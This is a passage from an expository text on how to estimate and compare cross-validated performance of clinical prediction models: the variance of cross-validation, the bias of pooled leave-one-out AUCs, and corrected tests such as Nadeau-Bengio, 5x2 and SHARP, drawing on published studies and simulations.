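The usual confidence interval for a cross-validated error rate can be too narrow, because it treats the patients' errors as independent even though each patient also helped to train the models tested on other patients. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 patients with 1,000 predictors, of which only four mattered, and fitted a penalised logistic regression. The usual 90% intervals for the error rate missed the true value 31% of the time instead of 10%, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended 10%. A single run of cross-validation also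 cannot provide an unbiased estimate of its own variance, a result that Bates and colleagues credit to Bengio and Grandvalet (2004).

### Two roles for every patient

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, worked out where this variance comes from. Each patient affects the result in two roles, once as a test case and again as part of the training data for the models that other patients test. The random splits determine how much weight a patient has in each role. O'Connell and Speiser derived an exact formula for the variance in terms of these weights. It separates into two parts:

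variance of the result = sampling variance + split noise

Sampling variance comes from having drawn these patients and not others, while split noise comes from randomly dividing them into training and test sets. Averaging over every possible split would remove only the split noise. All designs with training sets of the same size have the same sampling variance, so they differ only in split noise.

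K-fold cross-validation keeps split noise low by using each patient as a test case exactly once per run and as a training case the rest of the time. In Monte Carlo splitting, the number of times each patient is a test case depends on chance. With 200 patients and ten random 70/30 splits, a patient is a test case three times on average, but about six patients never are and about 30 are test cases five times or more. Some patients therefore affect the result more than others, and a new set of splits would give more weight to different patients.

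If we consider only the patients' role as test cases, S random splits with a fraction p of patients in training multiply the variance by 1 + p/((1 − p)S), compared with a design that tests everyone equally often. For 70/30 splits, the factor is 1.02 with 100 splits, 1.23 with ten, and 3.33 with one, because a single split tests only 30% of the patients. The standard error from a single split is therefore 1.8 times as large as it would be with equal testing. When the dataset is small, that is a large loss of precision in exchange for the simplicity of one test set.

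The AUC complicates this because it compares pairs of patients, and k-fold cross-validation normally compares only patients in the same fold. With 40 events and 160 non-events in ten balanced folds, each fold has 4 × 16 = 64 pairs, so one run uses 640 of the 6,400 possible pairs. Chance determines which pairs share a fold, which adds split noise that grows with the number of folds. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulations, the AUC had lower variance with five folds than with ten at every sample size they tried. Leave-pair-out cross-validation uses all 6,400 pairs but requires fitting 6,400 models. A variant with fewer models splits the events and the non-events into ten folds each and holds out every combination of one event fold and one non-event fold, which covers all the pairs with 100 models.

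The training role also affects the variance of a cross-validated AUC. Formulas such as DeLong's count only the testing role, so they can misstate that variance in either direction. In the same simulations, the terms that such a formula omits made up 45% of the leading part of the variance for the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between predicted risks and outcomes. O'Connell and Speiser tested their formula on a smooth kernel method, and its predictions were within about 6% of the measured variances. How much each role contributes has not yet been measured for boosted trees on a few dozen events.

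### What a thousand repeats can remove

If an analyst repeats K-fold cross-validation R times with new folds and averages the results, the formula becomes

variance of the average = sampling variance + (split noise of one run)/R

Suppose a study has 200 patients, 40 of them with events, and an AUC of 0.80. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.044, which can serve as an estimate of the sampling error. Suppose also that results from different random folds have a standard deviation of 0.016. One run then has a total standard error of 0.047. Averaging ten repeats reduces it to 0.044, and a thousand repeats bring no visible further reduction, because the study still has only 40 events.

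The first few repeats are still useful, especially as a replacement for a single split. Singh, Pencina and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Impact of train/test sample regimen on performance estimate stability of machine learning*, at a time when single splits were standard in cardiovascular imaging. They used data from 681 patients who had a heart perfusion scan, just over half of whom later needed a procedure to restore blood flow. They ran each train/test design with 100 seeds, using the same splits for every algorithm, and recorded the lowest and highest AUC.

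| Design | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Single 50/50 split | 0.739 to 0.833 | 0.759 to 0.841 |
| Single 70/30 split | 0.726 to 0.853 | 0.753 to 0.854 |
| Tenfold cross-validation | 0.783 to 0.802 | 0.789 to 0.810 |
| Tenfold cross-validation, 10 repeats | 0.791 to 0.797 | 0.797 to 0.802 |
| Bootstrap, 500 samples | 0.778 to 0.783 | 0.794 to 0.798 |

With a single 70/30 split, the choice of seed could change the AUC of logistic regression by 0.127. With ten repeats of cross-validation, that fell to 0.006. (Singh and colleagues also reported that the highest and lowest AUCs from single splits differed significantly. That is less impressive than it sounds, since the extremes of 100 random results typically lie about five standard deviations apart.)

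After ten repeats, random forest has a small but steady lead over logistic regression. In the second dataset, with 2,691 patients, logistic regression led instead, with AUCs of 0.792 to 0.795 in repeated cross-validation, compared with 0.772 to 0.777 for random forest. These results do not contradict each other, because the second dataset had different predictors and a different outcome, major cardiac events. Both results look almost free of error when judged only by the spread across seeds, but that spread does not measure how widely either ranking would hold in other datasets.

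Single splits are just as unstable in other clinical datasets. *Comparison of Internal Validation Strategies for Estimating Machine Learning Model Performance* studied one-year mortality in liver cancer and repeated the whole procedure, including tuning, for each of six 80/20 splits. AUC ranged from 0.731 to 0.892 for random forest, from 0.658 to 0.862 for XGBoost, and from 0.673 to 0.892 for CatBoost, another boosting program. Random forest's mean AUC was 0.023 above XGBoost's, but their standard deviations were 0.061 and 0.076. AUC can vary this much even without tuning. In *Classification of recurrence status after surgical treatment of chronic subdural hemorrhage*, XGBoost's AUC ranged from 0.640 to 0.804 over 20 splits with fixed settings.

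Cross-validated AUCs vary less than those from a single split, but they still depend on how the data are divided into folds. *Urinary extracellular vesicle microRNA profiles and prostate cancer biopsy outcome* reports a cross-validated AUC for 465 patients, from a procedure that also chose between kinds of algorithm. Five seeds for the folds gave AUCs between 0.681 and 0.726, with the highest coming from the original seed. How often the procedure chose each kind of algorithm also changed with the seed. In the liver cancer study, the original split was also near the top of the range for all three algorithms, and the blood smear network's headline result came from the best of its five seeds. In the subdural haemorrhage study, however, the original AUC of 0.688 was slightly below the mean of its 20 splits. These comparisons are possible only because the researchers repeated their analyses with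 other seeds or splits, which most studies do not do.

A ranking can also be very stable over splits. *Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures* repeated its full procedure on 100 random 70/30 splits of one dataset. Random forest had a higher AUC than LASSO, a form of penalised logistic regression, in 94 of the 100, with a mean lead of 0.020. Its lead therefore did not come from one lucky split, but this does not mean that it has a 94% chance of being the better algorithm. Suppose that the two are equally good in the population, but the patients who enrolled happen to include a few whose outcomes random forest predicts better. Those patients are in the dataset for all 100 splits, so random forest would tend to win repeatedly. Judging whether the lead would hold in a new sample of patients takes a significance test that does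 not treat the 100 splits as independent.

The same caution applies to a rule that Bouthillier and colleagues proposed. They would call one algorithm better if it wins in at least 75% of runs and the result is statistically significant. In their simulations, this rule kept false positives to about 5%. However, they defined an algorithm's performance as its average over splits of the dataset at hand, so the 5% refers to differences on that dataset, not in the population it came from. This distinction may be minor with a large benchmark, but it matters with 40 events.

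### Averaging over folds or pooling the predictions

Researchers can calculate a cross-validated AUC either by averaging the AUCs from each fold or by pooling the test predictions from all the folds and calculating one AUC. The two methods can give different values, and papers often do not report which was used.

Pooling predictions across folds compares patients scored by different models. If one model overstates every risk by the same amount, its AUC on its own fold doesn't change, but its patients rank too high in the pooled list. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018) warn in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* that the resulting bias can be arbitrarily large.

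The problem is worst in leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one patient at a time. Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*, note that this method is popular for small samples and rare events. The analyst has to pool the predictions because an AUC can't be calculated from one patient. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have the event, and a model ignores the predictors and gives every patient the event rate in its training set. When the analyst leaves out a patient with the event, 19 of the other 99 have it, so the predicted risk is 0.192. When the analyst leaves out a patient without the event, the predicted risk is 20/99, or 0.202. Every patient with the event therefore has a lower predicted risk than every patient without it, and the pooled AUC is 0 instead of 0.5.

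Real algorithms show the same effect in a weaker form, because they pull their predictions towards the average of the training data. They do so to different degrees, so the effect can change their ranking. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, ran three algorithms on random numbers, where a fair evaluation gives an AUC of 0.5. With pooled leave-one-out, random forest and nearest neighbours each averaged 0.48 and penalised logistic regression averaged 0.23, a gap of 0.25 on data with nothing to predict.

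Austin and colleagues removed the bias by also dropping one randomly chosen training patient whose outcome was the opposite of the held-out patient's, so that every training set had the same event rate. They reran several published analyses this way. In one that predicted chronic fatigue syndrome from blood tests, the AUC of a gradient boosting model rose from 0.818 to 0.824 and that of XGBoost from 0.796 to 0.817. These small changes shrank the gap between the two algorithms from 0.022 to 0.007.

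Folds with equal event rates also prevent this bias, but the rates have to be exactly equal. In the simulations with random data, holding out five patients at a time prevented the bias when one in five patients had an event. It failed when one in ten did, because a fold of five patients cannot have an event rate of exactly 10%.

Averaging within folds avoids the problem because each comparison uses a single model. However, every fold needs at least one event, and the AUC is very noisy in folds with only a few. Leave-pair-out combines the advantages of both methods because it compares every pair of patients, each under a single model. In two clinical datasets, *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* found that leave-pair-out, tenfold cross-validation with 20 repeats and a bootstrap correction all gave unbiased AUCs with similar errors. Leave-one-out was biased and had larger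 errors. So repeated tenfold cross-validation with averaging within folds is enough for most studies.

Pooling makes more sense for measures such as sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, recommends it because readers can recalculate every such measure from the pooled counts of correct and incorrect classifications. They cannot recalculate an AUC from those counts.

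### Reading a standard deviation over folds

*Development and internal validation of a prediction model for hypoxic hepatitis* (Cui, Sun and Zhang, 2026) reports all of these quantities side by side. Hypoxic hepatitis, which is liver damage from a lack of oxygen, occurred in 57 of 626 patients after coronary bypass surgery at a Beijing hospital. The researchers gave three algorithms the same three predictors and ran fivefold cross-validation five times.

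| Algorithm | Cross-validated AUC | Standard deviation | Pooled AUC (95% interval) | AUC on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.039 | 0.902 (0.884 to 0.920) | 0.907 |
| Random forest | 0.911 | 0.047 | 0.909 (0.891 to 0.928) | 1.000 |
| XGBoost | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.929 (0.914 to 0.944) | 0.972 |

Cui and colleagues attribute random forest's perfect score on its training data to overfitting, and they are right to disregard that score. But the score does not show that the forest does badly on other patients, since its cross-validated AUC is slightly higher than logistic regression's.

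The paper does not define the standard deviations, but their size suggests that they describe the 25 fold results. Each fold has about 125 patients and 11 or 12 events. Cui and colleagues' interval for logistic regression on all 626 patients, 0.867 to 0.946, implies a standard error of 0.020. For a fifth of the patients, it would be about √5 times as large, or 0.045, which is close to the standard deviations in the table. So the 0.039 mainly reflects the noise in an AUC calculated from 11 or 12 events.

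This standard deviation describes how much the AUC varies from fold to fold, so the overlap between 0.904 ± 0.039 and 0.933 ± 0.033 does not show that the algorithms are too close to tell apart. If they shared the same folds, XGBoost could have led by about 0.03 in nearly every one while both AUCs rose and fell together. Checking this would require the fold-by-fold differences, which the paper does not report. It is also a mistake to divide 0.039 by √25 and conclude that the standard error is 0.008, because that treats the folds as 25 independent experiments. The folds share most of their training data, as *Model validation in machine learning* points out, and all come from the same 626 patients.

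The pooled intervals appear to contain a version of the second mistake. For logistic regression, the interval extends 0.018 on each side of the estimate, compared with 0.040 for the same algorithm on the full cohort, a ratio of 2.2, or almost exactly √5. Cui and colleagues do not explain their calculation, but pooling the predictions from all five repeats and treating them as if they came from 5 × 626 = 3,130 different patients would narrow the interval by this factor.

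Singh and colleagues do describe such a calculation. They applied DeLong's method to the combined predictions from all ten repeats, and their highest result for logistic regression has an interval of 0.787 to 0.808. For a single run of cross-validation the interval was 0.769 to 0.835, about √10 times as wide. Their bootstrap intervals combine 500 rounds of predictions and are narrower still. One of them, for a simple method called naive Bayes, runs from 0.748 to 0.753 although the AUC it accompanies is 0.766. (The AUC is an average over rounds and the interval comes from pooled predictions, so the two do not even describe the same quantity.)

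Multiplying the widths in the hypoxic hepatitis study by √5 gives rough intervals of 0.862 to 0.942 for logistic regression and 0.895 to 0.963 for XGBoost. These overlap for more than half their length, while the published intervals barely overlap. Because the two AUCs are correlated, the overlap alone can't show whether they differ. XGBoost's pooled AUC is 0.027 higher, which is about 2.2 standard errors if the correlation is 0.8 and 1.4 if it is 0.5, without accounting for the patients' also being used in training. XGBoost may well be better here, perhaps because the effect of time on the bypass machine is not linear, but the published figures cannot establish that. Cui and colleagues labelled the comparison exploratory and kept logistic regression as their main model.

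## Testing a difference between cross-validated AUCs

Researchers who have two AUCs from every fold usually subtract one from the other and run a paired t-test on the differences. For J differences with mean D and standard deviation S, the test statistic is

t = D / √(S²/J)

The common alternative is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the ranks favor one algorithm more than chance would explain. If one algorithm leads in all ten folds, the P-value is 2/1,024, or 0.002, the same as the probability that ten fair coin tosses all land the same way. Both tests treat the folds as independent experiments, although any two training sets in tenfold cross-validation share eight of their nine folds.

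### Two errors in the usual t-test

Most significance tests in machine learning ignored the variation that comes from the choice of training set, as Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, pointed out in 1999. The consequences follow from a little algebra, which Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, used in May 2026 to explain why these tests fail. Suppose each difference has variance σ² and any two differences have correlation ρ. Then

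expected S² = σ² × (1 − ρ)

variance of D = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

The first line shows that correlated results lie closer together than independent ones would, so the observed spread understates the true variance by a factor of 1 − ρ. The second shows that averaging more results does not remove the part of the error that they share. Dividing the second line by the first gives

variance of D = expected S² × [1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)]

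The t-test estimates the variance of the mean AUC difference by dividing the sample variance of the J fold differences by J, which ignores the correlation between folds. With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, the true variance is 2.1 times what the test assumes, and the standard error is 1.45 times as large. If the differences are normally distributed, the false positive rate is then about 15% instead of 5%. Most of this increase comes from ignoring the correlation when dividing by J. The correlation also makes the sample variance too small, but only by a tenth.

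One run of cross-validation does not provide enough information to estimate ρ and correct for it. The ten differences give a mean and a spread, but there are three unknowns: the true gap, σ² and ρ. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.04. If they are uncorrelated, the standard error of their mean is 0.013. The ten differences cannot distinguish this case from one with a larger true variance and a correlation of 0.5, which would produce the same spread on average but a standard error of 0.042.

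Repeating the cross-validation with new folds does not solve the problem. Zeng and colleagues point out that the result mentioned earlier, from Bengio and Grandvalet's *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2004), also applies to repeated runs. A valid test therefore has to assume something about the correlation or split the data differently.

### The corrected resampled t-test

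Nadeau and Bengio's correction does the former. It assumes that ρ equals the fraction of patients in the test fold, which is 0.1 for tenfold cross-validation. The term ρ/(1 − ρ) then equals the number of test patients divided by the number of training patients, so the statistic becomes

t = D / √[S² × (1/J + n_test/n_train)]

Suppose a study repeats tenfold cross-validation ten times, and the 100 differences in AUC have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The usual test has a standard error of 0.04/√100 = 0.004 and a t of 5.0, which gives a P-value of a few in a million. The corrected test replaces the variance factor of 1/100 with 1/100 + 1/9 = 0.121. The standard error is then 0.04 × √0.121 = 0.0139, t is 1.44 and the P-value is 0.15. The 95% confidence interval for the gap widens from (0.012, 0.028) to (−0.008, 0.048).

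More repeats make the two tests diverge further. The table keeps the mean at 0.02 and the standard deviation at 0.04.

| Runs of tenfold cross-validation | Differences | Usual t | Corrected t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.0 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 300 | 8.7 | 1.48 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 1.50 |

As cross-validation is repeated more times, the usual t statistic grows without limit, even though the study has no new patients. The corrected t levels off at 1.50 because the 1/9 term in its formula stays the same. With ten runs and the same standard deviation, the true AUC gap would have to be about 0.04 for the corrected test to have 80% power.

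The test's weak point is its assumed correlation, ρ, because the actual correlation depends on the algorithms and the data as well as the size of the test fold. In the ten-run example, if ρ were 0.2, the correct t would be 0.98, and if ρ were 0.05, it would be 2.0, at the edge of significance. Nadeau and Bengio designed the correction for repeated random splits. Other researchers later extended it to repeated K-fold cross-validation, where the correlation between folds of the same run differs from the correlation between folds of different runs.

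Even so, the correction can change how strong published results look. In the mild cognitive impairment study mentioned earlier, random forest had a higher AUC than penalised logistic regression in 94 of 100 random 70/30 splits. If the differences were roughly normal, their mean was about 1.55 standard deviations above zero, which gives a t of 15.5 by the usual formula. The corrected formula replaces the variance factor of 1/100 with 1/100 + 30/70, which reduces t to about 2.3 and gives a P-value of about 0.02. Random forest's lead therefore probably extends beyond the patients who happened to enrol, but the evidence is much weaker than it looks from 94 wins in 100 splits.

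In the hypoxic hepatitis study, XGBoost's AUC was 0.029 higher than logistic regression's over five runs of fivefold cross-validation. Assuming that the published standard deviations describe the 25 folds, this difference would be significant under the usual t-test even if the two algorithms' AUCs were uncorrelated across folds. Under the corrected test, it would be significant only if their correlation was above about 0.75. A correlation that high is quite possible for two algorithms that use the same three predictors, but confirming it would require the fold-by-fold results.

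The correction also fails if the analyst enters run averages instead of fold results. In the earlier example, averaging the ten folds within each run would give ten values instead of 100. These averages come from the same patients and differ only because of the random splits, so their standard deviation might be 0.006, and the corrected formula would then give a t of about 7. The formula allows for the correlation between folds, but run averages are much more strongly correlated. Zeng and colleagues found that some published studies had misapplied the test, and this particular mistake produced a high false positive rate in their simulations. They ask researchers to report the number of folds and repeats, the exact test, and how many values went into it.

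### The 5×2 test

In 1998, Dietterich proposed a test that instead changes how the patients are split. The analyst divides them randomly into halves A and B, trains both algorithms on A and tests them on B, then swaps the halves. This gives two differences in performance between the algorithms, from training sets with no patients in common. The analyst repeats this five times, hence the name "5×2". Within each repeat, half the square of the gap between the two differences estimates the variance. The test divides the first difference from the first repeat by the square root of the average of the five variance estimates, and compares the result with a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom.

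Here is an invented example with a mean gap of 0.02.

| Repeat | AUC gap, tested on A | AUC gap, tested on B | Variance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00020 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00080 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.00180 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

The average variance estimate is 0.00058, with a square root of 0.024, so t = 0.03/0.024 = 1.25. Significance at the 5% level requires a t of at least 2.57. With the fourth repeat first, t would have been 2.08, and with the second first, it would have been 0. The order of the repeats is arbitrary, but it changes t because the numerator uses only one of the ten differences.

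The test has low power because it takes its estimate of the gap from a single half of the data, which makes the estimate noisy, and discards nine others. A later version, the 5×2 F-test, combines all ten estimates and has more power, but in this example its statistic is 1.21, below the 4.74 required for significance.

Another conservative option is the empirical test of differences, used in a few brain imaging studies. Its P-value is twice the fraction of results that favour the algorithm with fewer wins. For the cognitive impairment study, this is 2 × 6/100 = 0.12, compared with about 0.02 from the corrected t-test. In the earlier example, the 100 differences have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04. If they are normally distributed, about 31% fall below zero, so the P-value is about 0.6. Extra repeats do not make the P-value too small, but they do not help the test much either,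 because it uses the spread of individual results in place of the uncertainty of their mean.

### How often published tests ignore the folds

Zeng and colleagues searched for biomedical studies that used cross-validation to compare models and were published between June 2020 and June 2025. They limited the search to journals with an impact factor of at least 15, which they expected to have the strictest statistical review. Of the 2,400 studies they found, 1,875 compared at least two models on the same test data. A language model first screened the studies, but it often reported a significance test where there was none, so the researchers themselves read all 1,197 studies it had flagged.

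In 1,008 of the 1,875 studies (54%), the comparison did not clearly include a significance test or a confidence interval. Another 602 had a test or interval that did not use results from individual folds or that the researchers could not reconstruct. After further exclusions, mostly of studies that reported only intervals, 210 remained. Of these, 204 (97%) used a test that assumes independent folds, most often the paired t-test or the Wilcoxon test. The other six used tests that allow for the dependence between folds. Four used the corrected t-test, one the 5×2 test and one a version of the empirical test.

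The 97% applies only to studies that tested results from cross-validation folds and explained how, not to all model comparisons. Some of the 602 excluded studies may well have used a proper test on separate patients. The 204 studies are 11% of those that compared models. In the full set, the more common problem is that readers cannot tell whether a study ran any test.

Invalid tests were no less common in journals with higher impact factors or stricter policies. Sharing data or code made no detectable difference, and the proportion of invalid tests did not fall over the five years. With only six valid studies, the survey could have missed moderate differences between these groups, but it found the problem in every group. Zeng and colleagues, who acknowledge using invalid tests in their own earlier papers, attribute the errors to a lack of knowledge rather than carelessness. That seems plausible,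 since a reviewer who reruns the shared code will get the same wrong P-value.

### How many false positives these tests produce

Measuring the false positive rate requires two models that are equally good by design. Zeng and colleagues drew a sample of 100 to 2,000 cases from a large dataset and made two copies. In each copy, they independently chose the same fraction of cases and shuffled their outcomes. They then trained the same algorithm on both copies, using the same folds, and tested both models on the original outcomes. Neither copy was better on average, so any significant difference was a false positive. They repeated this on up to 100 separate samples for each setting.

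The four datasets contained images of handwritten digits, brain measurements for predicting age, maps of forest cover and networks of metabolic reactions. Combining them with different sample sizes, amounts of shuffling and tuning methods gave 420 scenarios.

| Test and data | One run of tenfold cross-validation | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test or Wilcoxon test, all 420 scenarios | about 19% | 77% |
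| Paired t-test on fold averages, metabolic data | 24% | 81% |
| Paired t-test on individual cases, metabolic data | 38% | 84% |
| Paired t-test on fold averages, forest data | 13% | 72% |
| DeLong's test, forest data | 21% | 77% |

All of these rates should be 5%. With more than 30 runs, the rate for the paired t-test kept rising towards 100%. Two equally good algorithms will almost never perform identically on a particular set of patients, and with enough repeats this accidental gap becomes statistically significant if each repeat is counted as new evidence.

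Many clinical papers apply DeLong's test to cross-validated predictions, which makes it the most relevant test for them. Because it does not account for the patients' role in training, it gave false positives in these simulations about four times as often as it should have, even with a single run. With 30 runs, counting the same patients repeatedly presumably makes the problem worse, just as it made the intervals in the previous section too narrow by factors of √5 and √10.

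The haematoma study from Novi Sad also used DeLong's test in this way. If its P-values were too small, as the simulations suggest, its finding of no significant differences would still stand. But the estimate that the study could have detected an AUC gap of 0.031 was probably too optimistic.

These percentages are not precise estimates for clinical AUCs, because the DeLong result comes from one dataset on forest cover and the t-tests compared accuracy, explained variance or squared error, not AUC. The correlation between folds could be higher or lower when comparing, for example, logistic regression and XGBoost on a few dozen events. But reusing patients creates dependence whatever the performance measure.

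### The split-half test

Zeng and colleagues propose a test, SHARP (Split-HAlf RePeated). The analyst randomly divides the patients into two halves and runs a complete cross-validation of both algorithms within each half. Averaging across the folds gives one performance gap per half. The analyst then divides all the patients again and repeats the process, typically 30 or 60 times.

The two halves have no patients in common, for training or for testing, so their gaps are independent. Halves from different repeats do share patients, so their gaps are correlated. This difference makes it possible to estimate both unknowns. If a single half's gap has variance σ² and gaps from different repeats have correlation ρ, then

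average squared difference between halves of the same repeat = 2σ²

average squared difference between halves of different repeats = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Suppose the first average is 0.0018 and the second is 0.00108. Then σ² is 0.0009, and the ratio of the two averages is 0.6, so ρ is 0.4. With J repeats, the variance of the overall mean gap is

σ² × [1/(2J) + ρ(J − 1)/J]

For 60 repeats, this variance is 0.00036, which gives a standard error of 0.019. A mean gap of 0.02 would therefore be far from significant. The published test estimates σ² and ρ by maximum likelihood, assuming no true gap, but it relies on the same two comparisons.

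SHARP kept the false positive rate near 5% in nearly all of the 420 scenarios. The 5×2 t-test and the empirical test also controlled it, but had much less power. On average, SHARP with fivefold cross-validation detected true differences 27.8 percentage points more often than the 5×2 t-test. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference 96% of the time.

The corrected t-test's false positive rate was significantly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with fivefold cross-validation and in 44% with tenfold. But when the researchers simulated the data in another way, the test controlled false positives and had about the same power as SHARP. Its assumption about ρ is evidently good enough for some data but not for others, and an analyst with one dataset cannot tell which kind it is.

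SHARP's main drawback is that it halves the training data. In a study of 200 patients with 40 events, each half has 100 patients and 20 events. Fivefold cross-validation within a half trains each model on 80 patients with 16 events and tests it on 20 patients with four events. Fivefold cross-validation on the full study would train each model on 160 patients with 32 events. If a flexible algorithm such as XGBoost needs more data than logistic regression to do well, SHARP could correctly find that logistic regression is better with 80 patients, even though XGBoost would be better with 160.

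Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend SHARP as the default but consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative when there are few patients. Many clinical comparisons have few patients. For a study with 28 events, like the one in Novi Sad, the corrected t-test is more practical, though a P-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence of a difference.

### Reassessing published results

A finding can be true even if the test used to support it was invalid, and Zeng and colleagues do not claim that 97% of the studies contain false positives. As long as no information has leaked from test to training data, the cross-validated AUC gap is still a reasonable estimate. Dependence between folds affects the P-value and confidence interval, but a large gap may remain significant under a better test. The comparison may also be a minor part of the paper that reports it. Zeng and colleagues recommend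 reassessing earlier findings rather than dismissing them.

For a paired t-test on fold results, readers can often do a rough reassessment themselves. The corrected t is the published t divided by

√(1 + J × n_test/n_train)

The corrected t-test divides the ordinary t by 1.45 for one run of tenfold cross-validation, 3.5 for ten runs and 6.6 for 100 random 70/30 splits. A published t from ten runs must therefore be at least 6.9 to remain significant at the 5% level. If the paper reports only the P-value and the number of folds and repeats, the reader can first calculate t from them. Readers can't make this adjustment if a paper omits the number of values in the test, and the adjusted result has the same weaknesses as the corrected t-test.

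### When the number of folds decides the result

A researcher can also get a different answer from the same data by changing the number of folds or repeats. Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Statistical variability in comparing accuracy of neuroimaging based classification models*. In each fold, they trained a logistic regression model and made two altered versions, one by adding random numbers to its coefficients and the other by subtracting the same numbers, so neither version had a systematic advantage.

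They did this with brain scans from three projects, to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, people with autism from those without, and boys from girls. They varied the number of folds from 2 to 50 and the number of repeats from 1 to 10. In the third dataset, going from one run to ten increased the share of significant t-tests by 49 percentage points on average. Going from two folds to 50 increased it by 7 points. The corrected t-test found significant differences less often, but its results still depended on the number of folds and repeats.

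These shares are not quite false positive rates. The two versions are equally good on average over many sets of random numbers, but each comparison used only one set, so adding the numbers may have produced a slightly better model than subtracting them. Detecting that difference would not be a false positive. Even so, the difference between the models' true accuracies cannot depend much on how often the analyst reshuffles the folds, so a rise of 49 points from repetition alone shows that the usual t-test is unreliable.

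Jafrasteh and colleagues then compared five real classifiers: logistic regression, random forest, a support vector machine, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. They tested each pair with 25 combinations of folds and repeats and four significance tests, which gave 100 results per pair. For the Alzheimer's data, mean accuracies were all between 0.78 and 0.80, yet some of the combinations produced significant differences. For the data on boys and girls, every pair had at least one non-significant result, even though nearest neighbours had an accuracy of 0.59 and the others had accuracies of 0.66 to 0.72.

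A researcher who tries several combinations of folds, repeats and significance test, and reports the one that gives a significant result, could support a wide range of conclusions. Published papers seldom explain why they used five folds rather than ten, so readers would have no reason to be suspicious. Choosing all three before looking at the results prevents this.

Jafrasteh and colleagues advise researchers with a single dataset to use either DeLong's test or McNemar's test, which compares the number of patients that only one model classifies correctly with the number that only the other does. They found that both tests depended less on the number of folds than the t-tests did, and that DeLong's test gave the fewest significant results overall. The latter finding is hard to reconcile with the 21% false positive rate that Zeng and colleagues measured for DeLong's test.

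The designs of the two studies probably explain much of the conflict. Jafrasteh and colleagues made the two models in each fold by altering the same trained logistic regression, so most of the variation due to the training patients cancelled out in the comparison. DeLong's test ignores that variation, which matters little when there is hardly any. Zeng and colleagues trained their two models separately on different noisy outcomes, so the variation remained. Clinical algorithms are also trained separately, so this second design is the better guide. Stability is not a sufficient reason to use DeLong's test on cross-validated predictions either, because a test can give the same answer for 5 and 50 folds and still be wrong.

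### Comparing two nearly identical algorithms

Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, proved that cross-validation can give a valid confidence interval for each of two algorithms but not for the difference between them, even under ideal conditions. They compared two versions of the Lasso with slightly different penalties. The Lasso is a form of linear regression with a penalty that sets small coefficients to exactly zero. The true relationship was linear, the data were normally distributed, and they measured performance by squared error.

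Their intervals concern the average error of the models that were actually trained in the folds, which is an easier target than an algorithm's average over all possible training sets. The usual interval for this target counts only the variation between test patients. It is valid if replacing one training patient has a negligible effect by comparison, or more precisely if

r = n × γ/σ²

shrinks towards zero as the number of training patients n grows. Here σ² is the variance of the result across test patients. γ measures how much the result for a test patient changes when one training patient is replaced, leaving out any change that is the same for all test patients.

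For a single Lasso, σ² settles at a fixed value because outcomes always contain some noise, while γ shrinks quickly, so r goes to zero and the interval is valid. For the difference between two Lassos, the noise in the outcomes largely cancels, and σ² shrinks in proportion to 1/n². The effect of replacing a patient shrinks too slowly to offset this, so r grows at least as fast as √n. With a hundred times as many patients, r would be at least about ten times as large.

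The comparison fails because of how the Lasso handles predictors with no real effect, and one such predictor is enough. A slightly larger penalty moves a nonzero coefficient a little closer to zero but leaves a zero coefficient unchanged. Replacing one patient can change a useless predictor's coefficient from zero to nonzero or back, which creates or removes a small difference between the two models. In simulations with ten predictors, six of them useless, and 100 to 100,000 observations, intervals that worked for one Lasso were much too narrow for the comparison.

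The result concerns squared error, so it does not carry over directly to a table of clinical AUCs, and Bayle and colleagues make no claims about algorithms they did not study. In their simulations, comparisons of ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, remained stable. Random forest and logistic regression usually make more distinct predictions than two versions of the Lasso, so the noise in their difference need not vanish in the same way. The closest clinical parallel is a comparison of two boosting programs, or two settings of one program, where the predictions are nearly the same and the AUC gap is often a few thousandths.

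Bayle and colleagues also describe an interval for the difference that is valid in large samples whenever each algorithm's own interval is valid. The analyst calculates a 97.5% interval for each algorithm, then takes the largest and smallest differences that the two intervals allow. This gives at least 95% coverage for the difference but does not use the correlation between the algorithms. For two AUCs with standard errors of 0.038, the interval would extend 0.17 on each side of the gap. With the same standard errors and a correlation of 0.9 between the AUCs, DeLong's interval for two fixed models on a separate test set would extend 0.033 on each side.

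## How selection and unequal treatment produce a winner

The tests described so far compare two algorithms that the researcher picked before seeing any results. For most clinical tables, the researcher sees five or ten AUCs and then names the highest. Some algorithm always has the highest AUC, even if all of them are equally good.

### The lead that chance gives to the best of five

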